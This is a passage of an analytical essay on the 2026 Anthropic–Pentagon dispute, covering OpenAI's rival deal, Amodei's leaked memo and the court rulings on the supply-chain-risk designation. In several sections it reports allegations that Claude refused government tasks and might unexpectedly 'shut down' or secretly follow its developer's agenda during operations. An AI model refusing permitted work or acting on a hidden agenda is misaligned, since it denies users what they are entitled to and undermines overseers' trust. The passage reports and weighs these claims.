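Neither man is a good judge of the other's motives. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese summary of an extract from a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, reports that in 2017 Amodei objected to "Countries", a plan under which OpenAI considered letting governments, including those of China and Russia, compete to buy early access to its future AI. When Amodei and six colleagues announced their resignations in December 2020, OpenAI removed them from the video meeting and locked their laptops. The two sides had discussed whether they could criticise each other in public afterwards. Amodei's private notes from his time there include the line "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", and a memo by OpenAI's former chief scientist,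 Ilya Sutskever, put "Lying" at the top of a list of Altman's habits, according to Tech Brew. Altman recently called an Anthropic Super Bowl campaign "clearly dishonest", and OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic in another leaked memo of inflating its revenue figures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*. Sutskever's list is a reason to take Amodei's accusation seriously, but it concerns Altman's earlier conduct. On 27 February Amodei had just lost a major customer to someone he had distrusted for years, and he was likely to interpret anything Altman said that day uncharitably.

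### "Opportunistic and sloppy"

Altman began to concede mistakes before the memo leaked. On Saturday night he said the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good". In an internal message he posted on X on Monday 2 March, he wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" to get the agreement out on Friday. He said the company had sincerely wanted to calm the dispute and prevent something worse, but he thought the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

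Altman said that the deal "looked" opportunistic and sloppy. Bloomberg Government's headline, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), kept that word. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article referred to "an 'opportunistic and sloppy' deal", which presents a remark about appearances as a confession. Altman admitted to haste and poor communication. By amending the contract, he accepted in practice that the first version had not made the surveillance limit clear enough. He did not admit that he had acted opportunistically or said anything untrue, and he continued to defend the decision to make a deal.

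His explanation for the hurry is only partly convincing. Hegseth had announced the designation nearly five hours before Altman finished negotiating, so a quick deal could no longer prevent it. But Altman was also worried about a larger risk. Kahn reports that OpenAI thought the government might nationalise an AI lab, or force one to supply its technology on the government's terms. Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to do so under the Defense Production Act, though the Pentagon later dropped the idea. Having OpenAI available may have made the government less inclined to compel Anthropic, but that is a guess.

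On Saturday, Altman said that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if the deal calmed relations between the Pentagon and the industry, and that if it didn't, people would go on calling the company "rushed and uncareful". A few days later, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

### Was the public unconvinced?

Amodei told his staff that most people saw OpenAI's deal as "sketchy or suspicious". He cited Claude's second place in the App Store as evidence that Anthropic was winning. Within a day, Claude reached first place for the first time.

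That ranking is limited evidence. It is based on recent downloads of free iPhone apps, so it reflects people trying Claude and shows very little about the far larger number who already used ChatGPT and kept using it. Claude was also climbing the chart by Thursday, before OpenAI had a deal to announce. Some of the new users were presumably responding to Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, or just to the publicity, and had no opinion about Altman's honesty.

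A more dramatic figure, a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls after the deal, appears in Atlas Daily's *Dario Amodei Just Declared War on Sam Altman*, which does not name a data source. Even if the figure is correct, readers can't judge its scale without knowing the normal number of uninstalls. Suppose 100,000 people delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day. A 295% rise would bring that to 395,000, or about 0.04% of the more than 900 million users that The Guardian reported, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Amends Pentagon Deal As Sam Altman Admits It Looks 'Sloppy'*. That would be a serious protest, but nearly all users would still have kept the app.

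People also showed their anger by promoting a "delete ChatGPT" campaign on X and Reddit. Protesters covered the pavement outside OpenAI's San Francisco office with hostile chalk graffiti, while the graffiti outside Anthropic's office was mostly praise. But these were people who cared enough to act, so their actions don't show what the general public thought, and download charts are a much weaker measure of public opinion than a poll.

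Amodei's claim about the media was slightly premature. Some early reports accepted that the two companies had the same limits. Engadget, for example, said it was unclear why the government would work with OpenAI if its models had the same guardrails as Anthropic's. Coverage became more sceptical over the weekend, after OpenAI published its clauses and lawyers read them.

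## Did OpenAI sign to placate its employees, and Anthropic refuse to prevent abuse?

Amodei was probably right about Anthropic's motive and mostly wrong about OpenAI's. He told his staff that the main reason OpenAI took the Pentagon's deal and Anthropic did not was that "they cared about placating employees, and we actually cared about preventing abuses", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*. He knew his own reasons for refusing, which are consistent with the large risk Anthropic took, but he could only guess at OpenAI's. OpenAI's leaders worked hard to reassure their staff, but that can't be why they signed, because the employees who had spoken up had asked them to refuse the Pentagon's demands.

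A more plausible version of the claim is that OpenAI wanted the deal for other reasons and needed only enough safeguards to satisfy its staff, whereas Anthropic needed safeguards that worked.

### Why motives are harder to judge than contracts

Reading a full contract shows what it permits but not why a company signed or refused it, and a company usually has several motives for a decision. OpenAI's promise to send cleared engineers to the Pentagon would look the same whether Altman wanted to catch misuse or calm his staff. The most useful evidence is therefore any action that required a company to give something up, or that it would not have taken if it had cared only about appearances.

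Amodei based his judgment partly on his history with Altman. He wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often" from Altman, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Their long feud is a reason to treat that judgment with caution.

### Palantir's offer

Amodei also cited Palantir's offer of a classifier, which he took as an attempt to placate Anthropic's staff. In the passage The Decoder quotes, he presents this as what Palantir "assumed", so the wording is probably his paraphrase of the pitch rather than Palantir's own words.

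The Daily Beast reported that he swore the Pentagon had made the same assumption. If so, the Pentagon may have expected that OpenAI would also want something to show its staff, but that wouldn't be evidence of OpenAI's aims. The Palantir story has even less to do with OpenAI, which reportedly does not work with Palantir on Pentagon contracts.

Palantir had its own reason to want a settlement. *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (Gioino, 2026) says that Palantir's AI platform depends on models such as Claude, and that losing Claude could force the company to rebuild its products mid-contract. Palantir might have offered the classifier because it believed the classifier would work, or because it hoped Anthropic would accept it and sign.

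Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, discussed the dispute at a conference around the time the memo leaked. He called Palantir "the anti-surveillance company" and warned that the government would nationalise AI companies if they took people's jobs while refusing to serve the military. In the remarks Gioino reports, Karp does not address Amodei's story about the classifier.

### What did OpenAI's employees want?

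On Thursday 26 February, the day before the deal, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on Friday. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The total eventually reached nearly 900, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026), or almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

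These totals overstate the pressure on Altman, since many of the signers worked for Google. According to Gizmodo, 96 OpenAI employees had signed before the company announced its deal. Many OpenAI employees, including vice presidents and department heads, also signed a letter asking the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's supply chain risk designation. But Altman opposed the designation too, so signing that letter did not mean defying him.

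Staff disagreed about the deal itself. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*, Gold reports that one employee told CNN many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon. The employee said many also saw a need to support the government in its competition with China, but thought OpenAI had rushed an important contract.

Aidan McLaughlin's post that the deal wasn't worth it drew nearly 500,000 views. McLaughlin also called the internal discussion "overwhelming" and was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Briefly's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying* also quotes someone who thought OpenAI's contract quite likely gave firmer guarantees than Anthropic had ever had, but who admitted not knowing all the details of Anthropic's contract.

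At least one employee, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Some headlines overstated her seniority. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within its robotics division but had not led it. Hvylya reports that at least two senior employees left, one of them for Anthropic.

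### Did OpenAI placate its staff or listen to them?

OpenAI did both, but neither explains why it wanted a deal, because its talks with the Pentagon began before staff signed the letter. It also had an obvious commercial interest. On the Friday morning, it announced a $50 billion deal that built its technology into Amazon Web Services, an important part of the Pentagon's computing infrastructure, according to Hvylya.

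The effort to placate employees is easiest to see in how OpenAI's leaders described the agreement to them. In his Thursday memo, Altman wrote that he wanted to do "the right thing, not the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous", and promised an all-staff meeting and office hours. Goldman reported that at the meeting on Friday, Altman said the government was willing to put the red lines in the contract and would not force OpenAI to make its model perform a task it had refused. The clauses OpenAI published the next day were weaker than the terms Altman had described.

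Sasha Baker and Katrina Mulligan, two of OpenAI's national security executives, also spoke on Friday. One of them told staff that Anthropic's relationship with the government had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly by publishing blog posts. This explanation left out the disagreement over what the contract should prohibit. Kahn thought some of the executives' public posts over the weekend also seemed aimed at calming OpenAI's own employees.

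But OpenAI's leaders also told employees things they probably didn't want to hear. At Friday's meeting, the leaders said foreign surveillance had been their hardest concern about the deal, but they appeared to accept that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without spying abroad. On Tuesday, Altman told employees that OpenAI would have no say in the Pentagon's operational decisions, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. If Altman had mainly wanted to keep his staff happy, he could have been much vaguer.

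The amendment of 2 March is the best evidence that OpenAI listened. Within three days of announcing the deal, it got the Pentagon to accept explicit limits on the use of purchased data about Americans, which it would not have needed just to reassure people. Customers and outside lawyers were complaining too, so the change can't be credited to employees alone. OpenAI did not change the weapons clause, even though the open letter had covered both subjects.

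A company may have to prevent abuses to placate its employees, if they want abuses prevented and can check whether the company has done so. Amodei treated the two goals as alternatives. In 2018, employees' objections helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, though Google's managers may only have wanted the protests to stop. According to Nolan, Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work.

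Few OpenAI employees could read the classified contract, which made it harder for them to judge the deal. Nolan reported that Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety there, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the amended language, and that other employees and outside analysts wanted independent lawyers to review the full contract. Without such a review, most staff had to rely on their leaders' description of the deal, which on Friday had been too favourable.

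### What did Anthropic risk?

The contract was a small loss for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, less than 1% of the company's annualized revenue of about $14 billion a few weeks before the memo leaked, according to The Decoder.

Hegseth's threat to cut Anthropic off from the military's suppliers was far more serious. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers, and many of them presumably had military contracts or might want them. Amodei knew of the threat when he refused the Pentagon's terms.

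His willingness to take that risk is better evidence of sincerity than anything he wrote to his staff, but he could have had other motives. Anthropic also had employees to keep happy. Reuters, as quoted by The Decoder, reported that Amodei could no longer appear to give in "without alienating a core group of employees and consumers" who had come to Anthropic because of his stand. He may have felt some of that pressure before the break too. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the dispute was "an ego and diplomacy problem".

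The strongest evidence for Amodei's account is that Anthropic turned down offers he could have accepted if he had only needed something to show his employees. It rejected Palantir's classifier and the Pentagon's drafts that seemed to concede both exceptions but added qualifications such as "as appropriate", which few people would have studied. By Amodei's account, it also refused to delete the phrase about bulk data when that was the only remaining obstacle to an agreement.

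### Claude in the Iran war

Anthropic wanted to prevent a narrow set of abuses, and its two exceptions still let the military use Claude for most wartime tasks.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran within hours of Trump's order to stop using Claude. During the campaign, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which includes Claude, to help identify and prioritise targets, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Goldman. Planning that had once taken weeks happened almost in real time.

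This did not break Anthropic's rule on fully autonomous weapons as long as people properly reviewed the targets, but speed can make that review a formality. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets in a day and three officers divide them over ten-hour shifts. Each officer has six minutes per target, which may be too little to notice that a building is now a school. These numbers are invented, and the reports don't describe how carefully the military reviewed its targets. Anthropic probably didn't know either, because it could see little of the Pentagon's work.

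Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude in the war. On 5 March Amodei offered to keep supplying the Pentagon at nominal cost for as long as necessary, so that troops would not lose their tools during active operations. Anyone who considers helping to choose bombing targets an abuse will find his claim about "preventing abuses" hard to accept. According to Gold, some OpenAI employees were frustrated that observers treated Anthropic as heroic after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny.

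In February 2026, Anthropic also weakened a safety commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more powerful. It would no longer unilaterally hold back from developing a model just because it did not yet know how to make that model safe. Goldman cites this as an example of competition affecting safety at both companies. She also notes that OpenAI removed its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024.

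The change shows that Anthropic will abandon a promise when keeping it becomes too burdensome. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would abandon the two exceptions, because the scaling policy governs which models Anthropic builds, not what its customers do with them. In the same month, Anthropic kept the exceptions despite Hegseth's threats.

### "A gullible bunch"

Amodei called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch." Critics, some of them broadly sympathetic to Anthropic, pointed out that many of those employees had publicly supported its red lines (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). The open letter was already public when Amodei wrote the memo. He may have meant only the employees who had not signed it, but none of the published excerpts makes that distinction.

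The remark was also a poor prediction. Within days, OpenAI employees such as Leo Gao and McLaughlin publicly criticised the deal. Wang reposted legal analyses on both sides, including one that called the amended terms "weasel language".

Days after the memo leaked, more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the designation. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI, Nolan reported.

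## Did the administration punish Anthropic for not praising or funding Trump?

The administration probably didn't punish Anthropic for not praising or funding Trump, or at least not mainly for that. It went much further than it needed to if it only wanted to stop using Claude, so it was punishing the company, but the evidence points to two other reasons. Anthropic had refused a contract term and had criticised the government's position in public. A federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated for the criticism. Two of three appeals judges in Washington, reviewing a narrower measure, thought the Pentagon had acted because of the refusal. No judge found that Anthropic was punished for not donating to Trump or praising him.

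Amodei's claim was more modest than many headlines about it. He gave his staff five reasons why the Pentagon and the administration "do not like us": Anthropic had not donated to Trump, had not given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, had told the truth about matters such as job losses, and had held its red lines. These were reasons for the dislike, and officials can dislike a company for its politics but cut it off for another reason.

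### Donations

Amodei was right that the companies' leaders differed in their financial support for Trump. The Daily Beast reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump super PAC, which is a fund that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. MAGA Inc.'s election filing for the second half of 2025 listed the money under the names of Brockman and his wife, Anna. Tangermann reports in *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* that Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024. Both gifts were personal, so Amodei's phrase "OpenAI/Greg" blurs the distinction between the company and its president.

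Anthropic was also spending on politics. On 12 February 2026, two weeks before the break, it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. Brockman, by contrast, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes many such rules. If political money did affect how officials saw Anthropic, that gift may have annoyed them more than the lack of a donation to Trump.

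Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic cannot show whether donations affected how the administration treated them. OpenAI's leaders had donated, and the company had also accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause, while Anthropic had done neither. A better test would be a company that refused the clause even though its leaders had donated generously, but there doesn't seem to be one.

Anthropic was no more generous to Trump in 2025, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract that July, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of government. So failing to donate was clearly not enough to get a company punished. It may have left Anthropic with fewer friends in the White House once the quarrel began, though this is a guess.

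### "Dictator-style praise"

Altman has praised Trump. On 21 January 2025, at the White House launch of Stargate, a plan to build data centres for OpenAI, he said, "We wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President." The next day he posted on X that watching Trump more carefully had changed his mind, and that Trump would be "incredible for the country in many ways". At a White House dinner for technology executives on 4 September 2025, he thanked Trump for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president".

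The praise was quite a change for Altman, who in a 2016 blog post had compared Trump's rise to Germany in the 1930s. But "dictator-style" is an exaggeration. Altman wrote in the same post on X that he would not agree with Trump on everything, and several other executives were just as complimentary at the dinner.

Besides withholding praise, Amodei had urged his Facebook friends to vote for Kamala Harris before the 2024 election and likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", as the press later reported. However, in a public statement in October 2025, he pointed out that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and that he had attended an energy summit with the president.

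No official seems to have complained publicly that Amodei didn't flatter Trump. If his attitude to the president did matter, his Facebook post insulting Trump is a more likely cause than his lack of praise. Officials still awarded the July 2025 contract after that post, though they may not have known about it.

### Regulation and job losses

The evidence that officials resented Anthropic's policy work is much stronger. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening people into passing laws that would hurt its smaller competitors, and he blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation. Anthropic had supported a California law that requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans. Amodei had also written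 in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

Sacks wrote a few days later that Anthropic had consistently presented itself as a "foe of the Trump administration". He denied that the White House was targeting the company and noted that the government had recently approved Claude for federal agencies. His statement supports Amodei's claim that the administration disliked Anthropic, but also suggests that officials who disliked the company were still willing to do business with it.

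These attacks came after the contract dispute began but months before it became public. Anthropic says the Pentagon first insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). But Sacks was complaining about regulation, and he didn't work at the Pentagon.

Amodei's warnings about job losses are harder to connect to the break. He said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Sacks may have had such forecasts in mind when he wrote of fear-mongering. But the Pentagon did not mention jobs in its stated reasons for the designation.

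### The government's own reasons

The administration's case was that the military must be able to rely on its tools, and that it could no longer rely on Anthropic's. Emil Michael set out the argument in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He described four ways in which the danger had grown:

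- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law.
- It wanted an approval role in operational decisions.
- It used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

An administration official was blunter, telling Axios, as quoted by Tangermann, that "you can't trust Claude isn't secretly carrying out Dario's agenda in a classified setting". There was some basis for worrying about unexpected refusals, since in 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which has more restrictions than the Pentagon's, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

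At a hearing on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't inspect them as it would hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. This concern is reasonable but applies to every company's models. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a more specific argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He wrote that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

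Michael's most alarming claim, made in a sworn statement on 17 March, was that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or disable a model after delivering it to the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In his next statement, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk that Anthropic might tamper with future versions.

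Other officials' conduct is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By April, the White House was discussing Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, with the company.

In their posts of 27 February, Trump attacked Anthropic as left-wing and woke, and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety. Hegseth also promised troops a "better and more patriotic service". Both men clearly saw Anthropic as a political opponent, but neither mentioned donations or praise.

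### Two laws and two lawsuits

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review one kind of designation, but that it generally can't be the first court to hear Anthropic's other claims. On 9 March, Anthropic therefore filed a petition in the D.C. Circuit and a broader lawsuit in San Francisco.

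The San Francisco case concerned Section 3252, the procurement law that covers sabotage by "an adversary". The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), lists more forbidden acts and does not limit them to adversaries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court read FASCSA as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product.

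| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen LeCraft Henderson |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest forbidden act | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Measures under review | The Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under FASCSA |
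| Main decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Why the government acted | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin first ruled on 26 March, granting a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the government's measures while the case continued. She called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the law firm Fluet's analysis on Chambers. The First Amendment protects free speech, including criticism of the government. She required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100, according to Internet Cases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

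She ruled on 27 August, after the government had filed its full record. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in that response. The government could still win if it proved that it would have, and not merely could have, done the same thing anyway.

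The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had met all three requirements. The main evidence of motive was Michael's memorandum. Besides using the phrase about the press, Michael complained in it that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". Lin also relied on the tone of Trump's and Hegseth's posts and on the order of events. Hegseth publicly announced the designation before officials had prepared any of the required findings, and Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make an example of the company.

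Lin wrote that the memorandum gave Anthropic's public statements as the principal reason for the designation. That seems a little overstated, since Michael listed the contract terms first and the press third. But Anthropic did not need to prove that speech was the principal reason, and the memorandum is good evidence that speech was a substantial reason.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms quietly. Lin rejected this partly because the government's lawyers had said that Anthropic might secretly alter its models "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as an admission that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the terms. Her inference is not very convincing, because Hegseth had offered Anthropic that option on 24 February, and the lawyers may only have been defending his decision after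 the fact.

The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence, because they went beyond what was needed to keep military systems reliable. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Instead, the government tried to remove Anthropic from every federal agency and every company that supplied the military. The agency that oversees housing finance stopped using Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to use it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

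Lin also found procedural failures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Lin held that the government violated Anthropic's right to due process by acting without first giving it a chance to respond.

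The judge ruled for the government on one of Anthropic's major claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. According to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), she entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation, so it no longer has legal effect.

One exchange at the July hearing came close to addressing Amodei's claim about Trump. Lin asked whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. The answer shows how much freedom the government wanted to preserve for future cases, but it doesn't show why Hegseth acted in February.

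### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on 19 May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

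On 25 September, Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon in case No. 26-1049. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The majority's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" in FASCSA. The law covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "deny" or disrupt its operation. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On this reading, a company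 that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch to turn Claude off. But they wrote that the Pentagon would need new versions, because it could not use AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic would shape each version's behaviour through training. They noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

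Henderson thought the two judges had taken "manipulate" out of context. The verbs around it describe sabotage and malicious acts, so she read it as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion too. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority's definition of a supply chain risk would probably also cover OpenAI, which trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training is enough, the law lets Hegseth designate almost any AI supplier, and the definition doesn't explain why he chose Anthropic, so his motive matters more.

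The majority did consider his motive. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that its exclusion was a serious penalty, but he could "discern no causal connection between the two". He wrote that Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after he rejected its contract term. Katsas thought that language like Hegseth's insults "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government has acted lawfully.

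Henderson sided with Anthropic because she concluded that the law did not authorise the exclusion. She therefore did not reach the free speech question, and she did not find that the government had retaliated against the company.

### Why did the courts disagree about the motive?

The rulings conflict less than they appear to in headlines. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. The court also did not have to decide whether Trump could ban Claude from civilian agencies or whether Hegseth could forbid military contractors to do business with Anthropic. Those orders are the hardest to explain as an ordinary response to a failed contract negotiation.

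The judges also focused on different speech. Katsas's timeline is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic was punished for its general views on AI, because the Pentagon had tolerated those views for years. Lin was more concerned with how Anthropic had aired the contract dispute, which became public only in January and February. She pointed out that nobody in the Pentagon had called the company a supply chain risk before then.

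Timing can't fully settle the matter, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised it in the same public statement on 26 February. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days earlier and tied the threat to the term, which supports Katsas's view. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, so Lin's explanation is still possible.

The Pentagon probably broke with Anthropic because Amodei refused the clause, and anger at the company's public defiance probably made the break so severe. If Amodei had accepted the clause on 27 February, the Pentagon would have had little reason to act that evening. Anthropic might have lost only the contract if he had refused quietly.

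On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the judges had overlooked the Pentagon's own words in finding no retaliation. It also complained that it had received "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", which normally get notice before the government designates them. The majority had excused the lack of notice because Anthropic had a chance to respond afterwards, and Hegseth had rejected its arguments on 3 June.

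The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that the September ruling, which for now keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, may not be final.

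### How do the rulings bear on the memo?

Lin's finding that the government retaliated for criticism is close to what Amodei told his staff, but Lin made no finding about whether the administration punished companies for not praising or funding the president. A company can protect itself from retaliation for criticism by keeping quiet, but that won't help if the administration also expects praise or money.

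Her ruling gives some support to Amodei's third and fourth reasons, because Anthropic's arguments for regulation and its warnings about AI are also public speech that officials disliked. But she held that the government had punished Anthropic for speech about military uses of AI. The D.C. Circuit rejected the third reason as a cause of the FASCSA exclusion, finding that Anthropic's support for more regulation was not why the Pentagon acted.

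The fifth reason, that Anthropic held to its red lines, has the most support. Katsas and Rao thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company would not give up those restrictions. They disagreed with Amodei mainly because they thought this was a legitimate reason to exclude a supplier. Their ruling doesn't support his accusation that others had colluded with the government.

### Did the leaked memo count against Anthropic in court?

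Michael cited The Information's article about the memo in his statement of 17 March, and the Pentagon put the article in the official record of its decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the memo in its August ruling and noted that the government was relying on it.

In the version in the record, the memo's best-known accusation, "straight up lies," applies to much of the Pentagon's messaging as well as OpenAI's. Press reports about Amodei's feud with Altman often left out the Pentagon.

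The memo can't have been a reason for the designation. Hegseth signed his determination on 3 March, and the Pentagon's index dates the article to 4 March. Lin found nothing to suggest that officials knew about the memo before then, and the determination did not mention it. She also did not treat the memo as evidence for Amodei's theory about Trump. In the Washington case, when Katsas considered retaliation, he discussed Amodei's January essay and 26 February refusal, but not the memo.

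Hegseth refused on 3 June to reconsider the FASCSA designation, after the memo had leaked. By then he could have read what Amodei thought of him and Trump, but there is no public evidence that the memo affected his decision.

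## What did Amodei take back, and what did the leak change?

Amodei took back the memo's tone but none of its specific claims. The leak did not cause the supply chain risk designation. It probably made a quick settlement with the Pentagon harder to reach, though the talks might well have failed anyway. In April Amodei met two of Trump's most senior officials at the White House, mainly because the government wanted a new Anthropic model.

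### The apology of 5 March

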